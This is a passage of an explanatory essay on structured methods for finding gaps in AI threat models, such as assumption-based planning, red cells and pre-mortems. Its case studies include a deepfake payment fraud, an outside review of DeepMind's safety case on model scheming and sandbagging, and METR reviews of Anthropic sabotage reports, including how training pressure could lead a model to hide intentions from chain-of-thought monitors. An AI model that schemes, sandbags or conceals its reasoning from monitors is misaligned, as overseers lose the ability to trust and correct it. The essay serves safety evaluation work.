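# Structured methods for finding gaps in AI threat models

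## What an AI threat model is and how it comes to have gaps

An AI threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, and where the AI makes a difference. Companies that build large AI models write threat models, as do the government institutes and independent evaluators that test those models. Nobody can test a system for everything, so they use the threat model to decide which abilities to test. A harm pathway is a chain of steps from an actor or a malfunction to a harm. A gap is a plausible and serious harm pathway that the threat model leaves out or wrongly rules out. When there is a gap, usually nobody runs the test that would have revealed the danger.

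Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can look only for abilities they think to investigate, so limited threat modelling will probably overlook some risks. They also describe a failure that is easy to confuse with a gap, in which evaluators test for an ability but underestimate it. On one benchmark of software attacks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory flaw. When a later project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt. The earlier evaluators had a test that others could improve, whereas no test would have existed if their threat model had omitted the ability.

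### From a threat model to a test

An evaluator usually starts by naming an actor and the actor's aim, then lists the steps the actor has to complete and asks at which step an AI system would reduce the skill, labour or money needed. The evaluator then designs a test for that step. Before testing begins, the developer also sets a threshold, a result that will oblige it to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

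Payment fraud with a cloned executive's voice is a useful example because a very similar fraud has happened. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The South China Morning Post reported that the message concerned a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with people he took to be the CFO and other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation and that the fraudsters had imitated the voices using video and audio from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Arup said in a statement published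 in Dezeen that nobody had broken into its internal systems.

The Arup fraudsters faked faces as well as voices. The table shows how an evaluator might describe a simpler version that uses only a faked voice.

| Part of the threat model | Payment fraud by a cloned executive's voice |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group outside the company, with no access to its computer systems; its aim is money |
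| Target | A finance employee who can send large payments, and through that employee the company's bank accounts |
| Steps | 1. The group picks an executive and collects public recordings. 2. It sends the employee a message about a confidential payment. 3. It follows up with a call in the executive's voice. 4. The employee sends the money. 5. Nobody checks with headquarters until the money has gone. |
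| AI contribution | Step 3: a voice model replaces a gifted human mimic, and the group can reuse it on other firms |
| Assumptions | Public recordings are enough to copy the voice; the employee accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity; one employee can release the money without a second check by another channel; the provider of the voice model does not notice or stop the misuse |

A widely reported crime suits this purpose because its steps are already public. Writing them out again doesn't help criminals, and readers can check most of the rows against what the police and the victim have said.

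An evaluator can use the table to design a test of the one step where AI contributes. The evaluator might play real and cloned speech over a telephone line to people who know the speaker, and count how often they accept the clone. The threshold could be the acceptance rate above which the developer withholds voice cloning from customers it has not identified. If the threat model had omitted the call from its steps, the evaluator would have no reason to run this test.

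### Google DeepMind's attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is a much larger worked example. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, added databases of past breaches, and chose seven representative attack chains, preferring attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting traffic between two parties, attacks through previously unknown software flaws, and two ways of injecting hostile code through websites. A standard scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage.

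Next they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that take the most resources, because more people could carry out an attack if AI made those phases much easier. Besides mining incident data, they took thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources that a specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI, would need to repeat each phase. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Weaponization, which means preparing the tools of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%.

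Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 unpublished hacking challenges that exercise the bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model that Google has since replaced, solved 11 of them, including one of the twelve hardest. They concluded from this that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is an overall judgement and the least rigorous step in their reasoning, because the paper has a numerical rule for what counts as a bottleneck but none for how many solved challenges would be too many.

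The exercise exposed a weakness in other people's threat models. Evaluators had concentrated on exploiting software flaws and, Rodriguez and colleagues argue, had neglected phases such as reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. The model they tested succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security, which covers avoiding detection and attribution, but on only 6.25% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Some of that difference may arise because the evasion tasks depended less on long runs of perfect syntax. Even so, testing exploitation alone would have missed operational security, the model's strongest area.

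The Arup fraud illustrates another omission from the framework, the skill of deceiving a person. Phishing is among the seven chains, and the misuse records include requests for help with fraudulent business emails, but the paper gives results for four other groups of skills: operational security, vulnerability exploitation, malware development and information gathering. According to the published account, the Arup fraudsters needed no malware and no intrusion, so an AI system could fail all 50 challenges and still supply the voice used to obtain the money. Rodriguez and colleagues were writing for people who defend networks, and a framework for cyberattacks need not cover every fraud. The omission becomes a problem when a reader takes a low score as evidence about fraud in general.

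The method also relies on past attacks. An expert can estimate what a phase cost in Stuxnet or the Equifax breach, but nobody can use those thirteen cases to estimate the cost of imitating several colleagues live at once, because none of the attackers tried it.

### The kinds of gap

A threat model for voice-cloning fraud can leave out an actor, a target or a step. It may list outside gangs but omit the former employee who knows how the firm approves payments. It may cover companies but omit private households, where a parent may hear what sounds like their child asking for money. It may also have the right actor and target but go straight from the message to the payment, leaving out the call between them. The model then includes the pathway but not the AI's part in it.

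A threat model can list every part of a threat and still miss the combination. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI classify cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack, and standard lists of each produce 560 combinations. That is far too many to model in detail, so they keep mainly those with historical precedent and drop those that look unrealistic, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded military targets. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios, and they mention a less familiar one that experts had raised with them, in which an AI agent attacks autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That may well be right, but they did not model those scenarios and offer no figures to support the claim.

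A false assumption produces a different kind of gap, in which someone considers a pathway but wrongly dismisses it. Before 2024, a sensible person could have written that criminals might imitate an executive, but that a finance employee would notice a fake colleague in a live meeting. Precedent supported this view, since the Hong Kong police said they had not seen a fake video conference in such a scheme before. Adding more actors and targets to the threat model would not have closed the gap, because the pathway was already there and only the reason for dismissing it was wrong. The same can happen with the amateurs Murray and colleagues describe, because the claim that they do not attack guarded targets is an observation about amateurs without capable AI.

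### Why a gap is hard to see from inside

Tests cover only the pathways somebody has written down, so a developer whose model passes every test cannot tell from the results whether the threat model is complete. Rereading the threat model does not help much either, because a list of dangers tends to look complete to the person reading it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this effect in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. In the version for experienced mechanics, the full tree had seven main branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. One group saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and divided the cases among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that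 was missing three of the branches.

The mechanics in the second group should have moved every case belonging to the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only about half. For example, if the three missing branches had accounted for 40 cases in 100 (an invented figure), "all other problems" should have grown by 40 but would have grown by only about 20, with the other 20 assigned to causes that were still listed. People without the mechanics' training did worse.

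Later work supports this finding. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* calls the effect pruning bias, and reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust completely. We can reasonably expect AI evaluators to do no better than the mechanics, who had seen many cars fail to start, because evaluators are often judging harms that have never occurred.

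The experiment has limits as evidence about threat models. It compared two groups' estimates with each other but not with repair records, so the estimates from the full tree cannot be treated as the true frequencies. Splitting a cause into several branches can also raise the share that people give it, so a longer tree is not necessarily more accurate. More important, the mechanics' task was to estimate frequencies, not to name what was missing. The result shows that people do not notice a missing branch when they look at a tree, but it does not show how well they would do if they tried to find one.

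Putting numbers on a threat model does not remove the problem. Where any one of several independent routes is enough for an attacker to succeed, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works as

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the chance of success by one listed route. Two routes with chances of 10% and 20% give 28%. A fuller version of the formula has one more factor, (1 − p₀), in which p₀, the "leak" term, stands for all the routes nobody has listed. If p₀ were 15%, the total would rise to about 39%. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that it matters and that they have not included every path. The caveat is honest, but a reader who takes away only the final percentage has a number that treats the list as complete. It is the mechanics' last branch again, this time with nothing in it.

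People who look for gaps in threat models disagree about why pathways are missed. Some blame assumptions that the team never wrote down and so never questioned, such as the belief that a familiar voice proves who is speaking. Others think that somebody on the team already doubts the threat model and has kept quiet. Another group thinks the knowledge sits outside the team, with the payment clerks and fraud investigators who know how the target works on an ordinary day. Those who favour systematic listing reply that the parts are mostly known, but nobody has examined all the ways of combining them. Others suspect that people keep returning to the same few ideas, however long they search. The least hopeful view is that human imagination is too limited to find every pathway. Barnett and Thiergart reason that AI systems may develop abilities so unlike human ones that nobody would think to write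 down the pathways they open.

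## Looking for unstated assumptions: assumption-based planning and red cells

Before the Arup fraud, people building a threat model could have ruled out a faked video meeting by assuming that staff would notice a fake colleague. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* gives a similar military example. A group of American officers met in 1940 to identify events that might lead to conflict, and one of them suggested a Japanese air attack on a US Navy base in Hawaii. The others dismissed the idea out of hand. The group had already identified the pathway but needed a way to examine its reasons for dismissing it.

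James Dewar helped develop assumption-based planning at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, and the best argument for it is his account of how people stop noticing their assumptions. An organisation bases a plan on assumptions that everyone involved can state. The plan succeeds, people stop mentioning the assumptions, and eventually only the standard procedures and habits remain. By then the assumptions are hard to challenge because everybody accepts them.

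Planning also creates new assumptions. In one of Dewar's examples, a manufacturer responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its production in an unusual way, which makes it dependent on interest rates staying stable for three years. Nobody studying the rival would have listed interest rates as a threat. Evaluators can also introduce assumptions through the tests they choose. An evaluator who tests cloned voices over a telephone line assumes that fraudsters will telephone, and a reassuring result makes that assumption easy to forget.

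Looking for assumptions can also take less work than searching pathway by pathway, because one assumption may be the reason for dismissing many pathways. If people cannot recognise an imitation of someone they know in a live conversation, for example, the evaluator has to reconsider fake job applicants and fake relatives as well as fake executives.

### RAND's five steps

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an earlier RAND report with the same main title, describes how the method grew out of work for the US Army, which was planning its doctrine as far as 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating trends towards a most likely future, an approach that looked much weaker after the Soviet Union collapsed. The RAND team started from the plan's assumptions instead. Their method improves an existing plan, so it suits a threat model well.

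Planners first list the plan's assumptions, meaning the assertions about the future that it depends on. Few organisations write these down, so planners usually have to recover them from documents, interviews and observation.

The second step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could make it false, even if the planners think that event is unlikely.

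For each assumption they pick, the planners then define a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which help the assumption hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. Planners can take these last three steps in any order. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world where the assumption has already failed and asking what the organisation could do today to prepare for it. A pre-mortem, the subject of the next section, also begins from an imagined failure.

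Suppose a company selling a voice model applied the method in 2023. Its threat model includes phone calls made with a cloned voice but excludes faked video meetings. Four of its assumptions might look like this.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters want money | Yes | No; nothing plausible would change it within a few years |
| The first message arrives by email | No; the fraud works through any channel | Yes |
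| Staff would recognise a fake colleague in a live meeting | Yes; it is the only reason for ruling out the meeting | Yes; software that imitates faces and voices is improving |
| Customers clone only voices they have permission to use | Yes; the company relies on it when deciding whom to serve | Yes; a customer can lie |

The third assumption needs a signpost. The company could run an experiment every few months in which people meet real and imitated colleagues live, and set in advance the detection rate at which it will stop relying on the assumption. This would be a better signpost than a police report of the first faked meeting, which would arrive only after the first loss. A lack of police reports would not be reassuring either, since victims may keep quiet.

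As a shaping action, the company could add a hidden mark to its synthetic speech so that meeting software can warn the listener. A hedging action has to work even when the employee is completely deceived. For example, a client firm could require staff to call headquarters on a known number before any large transfer. The Arup employee contacted headquarters only after he had paid. The evaluator could also hedge with little effort by building a test for live imitation while the threat model still treats the pathway as closed.

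The method is weakest at the second step, because the people who made the assumptions also judge which are vulnerable. In 2023, a team could have called the third assumption solid because there was no precedent for it failing. It helps to ask what could break the assumption rather than how likely it is to break, but someone still has to think of an answer.

The evidence for assumption-based planning is thin. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume the economy would always grow. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. In 1987, the team found that proposed military doctrine assumed an American lead in long-range weapons. The planners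 changed the doctrine, although the United States kept its lead. These accounts come from the method's developers, who give no comparison group and no count of the surprises it missed. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term. They propose judging it by whether planners find it useful, but planners could find a method useful and still overlook a critical assumption.

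### The assumptions missing from the list

One objection to listing assumptions is that the list will omit the ones nobody can see, which are the dangerous ones. Dewar suggests showing the list to someone who did not help write it, with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." That reader may add an assumption that was too obvious for the planners to mention. Dewar claims that planners find some of their most critical unstated assumptions this way.

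The fault-tree experiment is a reason for caution because the mechanics were also reading someone else's list for the first time. Dewar's caveat may help, because it invites the reader to search, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps enough. It would be safer for the newcomer to write a separate list before seeing the team's.

A searcher can also expose an assumption without first being able to state it, by looking for a real case where a conclusion similar to the threat model's turned out to be false, then working back to the belief that the case contradicts. This works only where a precedent exists, and it doesn't expose beliefs that the searcher shares with the team. The objection therefore still holds for assumptions shared by a whole profession, but it is weaker for those that one team has stopped noticing.

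### How a red cell works

Both remedies need someone assigned to use them. A red cell is a small group told to argue against its own side's threat model, whereas red teaming means attacking the AI system itself, for example by trying to make it produce forbidden output.

The name "red cell" comes from intelligence work. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, created the agency's Red Cell just after the 11 September 2001 attacks and told its analysts to challenge conventional thinking. Intelligence analysts also use a simpler exercise, the key assumptions check, in which they write down their current judgement, list every premise it needs, and ask why each must be true. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual published in 2009, illustrates the check with the 2002 Washington-area sniper attacks. Investigators had tended to look for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were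 two black men in a blue car. The check resembles the first two of RAND's steps but leaves out the signposts and actions.

A red cell should be assigned to show that the threat model is wrong, both about the pathways the team has dismissed and about those it has kept. At the voice-model company, the cell would have to argue that a faked meeting could succeed, even if its members believed otherwise. The cell's independence depends on who chooses its members and who can stop them from reporting their findings. Members should be people who did not write the threat model and do not answer to the person who wants the product released.

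The red cell needs access to internal information because many load-bearing assumptions concern facts that outsiders cannot check, such as how the developer trained a model. A named owner of the threat model should also answer each challenge in writing, and either revise the threat model, order a test or explain why neither is necessary. Without this requirement, the owner could ignore the red cell's challenges.

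The right to request a challenge does little good if nobody uses it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

The most detailed public example of this kind of challenge is outsiders' critique of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concluded that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

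The argument had two premises. The first was that a misaligned AI can't cause severe harm without both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own position and surroundings) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. DeepMind tested only the second premise. The first is the threat model, and if it is false, a model can fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

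*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter authors' tendency to look for support for their own case.

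Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the later, structured work developed. The more experienced reviewers spotted more. When the team returned to the notes at the end, they found significant points that the structured work had not taken further. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. This suggests that a red cell with one week instead of three months should spend it reading separately and then comparing notes. The evidence is the reviewers' own account of a single review, and they had studied the assessment method the week before they read the case.

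They then built a model of the system and a set of harm pathways independently of DeepMind's. The system model had eleven components, including the AI's tools, its memory, the monitoring and the people able to intervene. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one of the eleven, the language model at the core. The pathways included harm from ordinary unreliability and harm after staff had gradually lost their understanding of work they had handed over to AI, neither of which requires scheming.

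Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, on one estimate, cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. According to Barrett and colleagues, access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause this harm, without anyone in either company having to hide anything. The two cases count against a supporting claim in DeepMind's argument, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

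The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which in financial terms was a loss of more than $1 billion from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were accidents, but an accident is a valid counter-example to the claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The reviewers thought DeepMind had made that claim broad deliberately. Most of the safety case's text suggests that it concerns only scheming, and if so, a defender could fairly reply that somebody who intends harm would have to conceal that intention.

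The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities, because the set of situational-awareness tests was narrow and DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In the second, they objected to the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned by analogy with employees, but AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough in a safety-critical industry, and that a developer must also show that its organisation and working methods are sound.

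Only some of these findings concern gaps in the threat model. The counter-examples and the reviewers' own pathways do, because they describe routes to severe harm that DeepMind's first premise excludes. The counter-case about oversight does too, because the analogy with employees was DeepMind's reason for thinking stealth necessary. The reviewers also compared the safety case with DeepMind's wider safety framework, and noted that the framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories and does not cover a combination of the two.

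The criticism of the tests, by contrast, concerns evidence. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Better tests could answer that criticism without changing the threat model. The third counter-case also identifies no missing pathway, because it is about what a developer must prove before release.

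The reviewers also found what RAND would call a vulnerable assumption without a signpost. DeepMind's argument depends on its models lacking situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, but these abilities make an AI product more useful, so a developer will be working to improve them. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would end that period early.

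The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a release decision. They credit DeepMind with being unusually open about its reasoning and say the shortcomings reflect the state of the field. They found no systematic hazard analysis and, as outsiders, could not tell whether DeepMind had never done one or had not published it.

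### What METR learned from access

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with much more help from the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and in calls, and shared a review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which is close to a red cell. Anthropic's report listed nine pathways and covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

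METR's first step was much like RAND's. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to be load-bearing and asked the company to confirm each one and explain its answer. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure people who monitor the reasoning.

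Anthropic initially replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the best evidence in any of these reviews for asking about assumptions directly, because Anthropic had the relevant facts and still gave a mistaken answer that no outsider could have corrected from published documents.

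Access also let Anthropic respond before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Most of METR's criticisms were about evidence. It accepted that low risk on all nine pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its clearest point about completeness was that Anthropic had focused on whether an AI could spoil particular pieces of safety research and too little on the AI's influence over the direction of that research.

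METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, provides an almost exact case of Dewar's forgotten assumption. The reviewers noticed that the report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. They wanted Anthropic to state this as a load-bearing claim, as it had in the 2025 report. Anyone can check for such omissions by comparing a new threat model with the previous version and asking why each missing assumption was dropped.

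METR also objected to other assumptions that Anthropic had not defended in an earlier draft of the same report. Anthropic had mainly discussed misalignment from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR replied that misalignment could plausibly arise in other stages of training. Anthropic had also not considered that misaligned behaviour could spread among copies of the model outside the company and then reach copies inside it. METR dropped both objections after Anthropic revised the report.

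The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), identifies the plainest gap of the series. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR objected to the assumption that the danger required full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously and lead to the same dangers. METR could have found this assumption from the published argument alone.

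These reviews suggest that access helps most with questions of fact. METR could correct an answer about training or drop an objection once Anthropic had explained itself. Challenging a threat model's completeness depended more on reading the argument closely, and Barrett and colleagues raised some of the most far-reaching challenges with hardly any access. The comparison is loose, though, because the reviewers examined different documents from different companies, and Barrett's team set out to defeat the argument while METR set out to assess it.

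Access also came with limits. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. As a check on the company, it had wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it managed to interview only one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but did not, and METR hopes to limit such rights to the removal of confidential details. METR published lists of the objections it had dropped, so readers can see part of what the private exchange changed.

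METR has since done its own risk assessment as well as reviewing other people's arguments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. An assessor who doesn't start from a developer's argument is less likely to inherit the developer's assumptions, but will still make assumptions of their own.

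### Assigned and sincere dissent

A red cell is a group of people assigned to disagree, and psychologists have tested whether this improves decisions. In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decision-makers did better when a devil's advocate had criticised the recommended plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation. The experiments used laboratory problems, so they support organised criticism in general but do not show that it uncovers pathways missing from a threat model.

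In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with a person who sincerely held the minority view, and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated other people's thinking more. One likely reason is that listeners who know somebody is playing a part don't have to wonder whether that person is right. Assigned criticism therefore seems better than none but worse than sincere dissent, so whoever sets up a red cell should look first for colleagues who already doubt the threat model.

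Anthropic made some unstated assumptions when it judged that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. As METR pointed out, three at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been judging a different or easier threshold or had changed their minds on reflection.

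METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But it warned that going back only to the people who gave alarming answers could bias the result. A red cell organiser would have wanted the five to write down their reasons before anyone asked them to reconsider.

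## Asking why the threat model failed: pre-mortems

The five Anthropic employees gave their awkward answers because someone surveyed them. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, thinks doubts like theirs often stay private because people who know the flaw in a plan feel it would be impolitic to mention it. His remedy is the pre-mortem, in which a leader tells people that the plan has already failed and asks them to explain why.

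*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a project to give new algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. It turned out that the developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had also been reluctant to mention it.

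In a pre-mortem, the manager tells the team to assume the project has failed, so giving a reason for the failure is a contribution. If the manager only asked what might go wrong, anyone who answered would be casting doubt on a colleague's work. McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the American non-profit MITRE, remembers Klein running a pre-mortem at a kickoff meeting when she was a new graduate. She felt she had to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. That feeling encouraged her to find a flaw, whereas in most meetings it would encourage a newcomer to agree or stay silent.

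Klein also claims that people who worry about a plan still unconsciously assume it will work, which restricts what they look for, according to *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service summary of his 2003 book. If he is right, a pre-mortem should help even someone working alone. Most of the experiments test this claim rather than the one about silence.

### The procedure

The team must know the plan before the pre-mortem starts. In the 2003 version, which takes about an hour, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a complete and embarrassing disaster, but not its cause. Everyone spends three minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until nobody has any left. In Klein's 2007 version the project manager reads first, which probably makes it easier for junior people to read out theirs. The team deals with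 the two or three most worrying items, arranges another meeting for the rest, and rereads the list every three or four months.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, began using the method soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from an association of US Department of Energy contractors, describes their rules. They allow up to 20 minutes of silent writing and move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing at once. They also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. To rank the risks, each person can put sticky notes on the three that concern them most.

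That last rule may matter more than it seems to. A pre-mortem makes it easier to criticise, because everybody has been told to and nobody has to present a doubt as their own. But, as with an assigned devil's advocate, listeners can't tell which criticisms the speaker believes, so the sticky notes give people a way to show what they think.

Reading a list aloud still reveals who wrote it. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) includes a separate technique in which experts post their answers anonymously to a message board and discuss them there. A developer could collect pre-mortem answers this way if staff feared the consequences of speaking.

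Klein considers the pre-mortem more effective than a red team, his term for outside critics of a plan, much like a red cell. He objects that outsiders cost too much to bring back for repeated meetings. A pre-mortem is certainly cheaper, but its members may share all the team's assumptions, so the low cost is a reason to run one in addition to a red cell.

### A prompt for a threat model

A threat model is a judgement about what could happen, so "the project failed" is not quite the right announcement. *Modular interface* has a closer version, in which experts reach a decision, assume that it is incorrect, and explain why, first individually and then as a group. For the voice-model company in 2023, the leader might say:

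> It is two years after release. Criminals have used our voice model to steal a large sum from a company. The model passed every test that our threat model required. Explain how the theft happened.

The third sentence rules out the easy answer that somebody ignored a bad test result. The tests didn't catch the failure, so people have to look for what the tests left out or got wrong.

Suppose three people answer. One of them, an engineer, writes that the employee met the fake executive in a video meeting. The threat model had ruled this out on the assumption that staff would notice a fake. RAND's method would have found that assumption by listing, but the engineer reaches it without having to recognise it as an assumption.

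A sales manager writes that the criminals were customers of a reseller, and that the company had exempted this reseller from identity checks to win its business. The threat model doesn't include any resellers. Klein hopes for this kind of answer, because the sales manager already knew about the exemption but nobody had asked.

The person who ran the tests writes that the listeners in the telephone experiment knew the executive's voice well, whereas the employee who paid had just joined the firm and had never spoken to him. This is a weakness in a test rather than a gap in the threat model. It is still worth fixing, but the company should record it separately. Otherwise, a session that finds ten poor tests and no missing pathways will look like a successful search for gaps.

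### The 30% figure

The usual argument for pre-mortems relies on a 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

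Klein's 2007 article nevertheless says that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The experiment does not support the word "correctly", because someone who offers 13 reasons instead of 10 has produced 30% more even if the extra three are wrong.

*A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats Klein's claim, including the word "correctly", to people building machine-learning systems, and EFCOG cites studies showing an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The figure gives no reason to expect a threat-modelling team to find 30% more gaps, but a longer list may still help, since one new and serious pathway would justify reading many poor suggestions.

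### Experiments on confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem condition.

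Lower confidence is useful if a team is too sure of itself, but a team can lose confidence without finding any gaps. The later rise in confidence also warrants caution. A team that has just closed five gaps may feel that its threat model is complete, and this experiment doesn't show whether the team would be right.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar result with 53 students and a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Confidence fell further after a pre-mortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure improved idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding.

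### Experiments on what people found

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the study closest to a search for gaps, *How to catch a black swan*. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, so that it could explode near a target instead of only on contact. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

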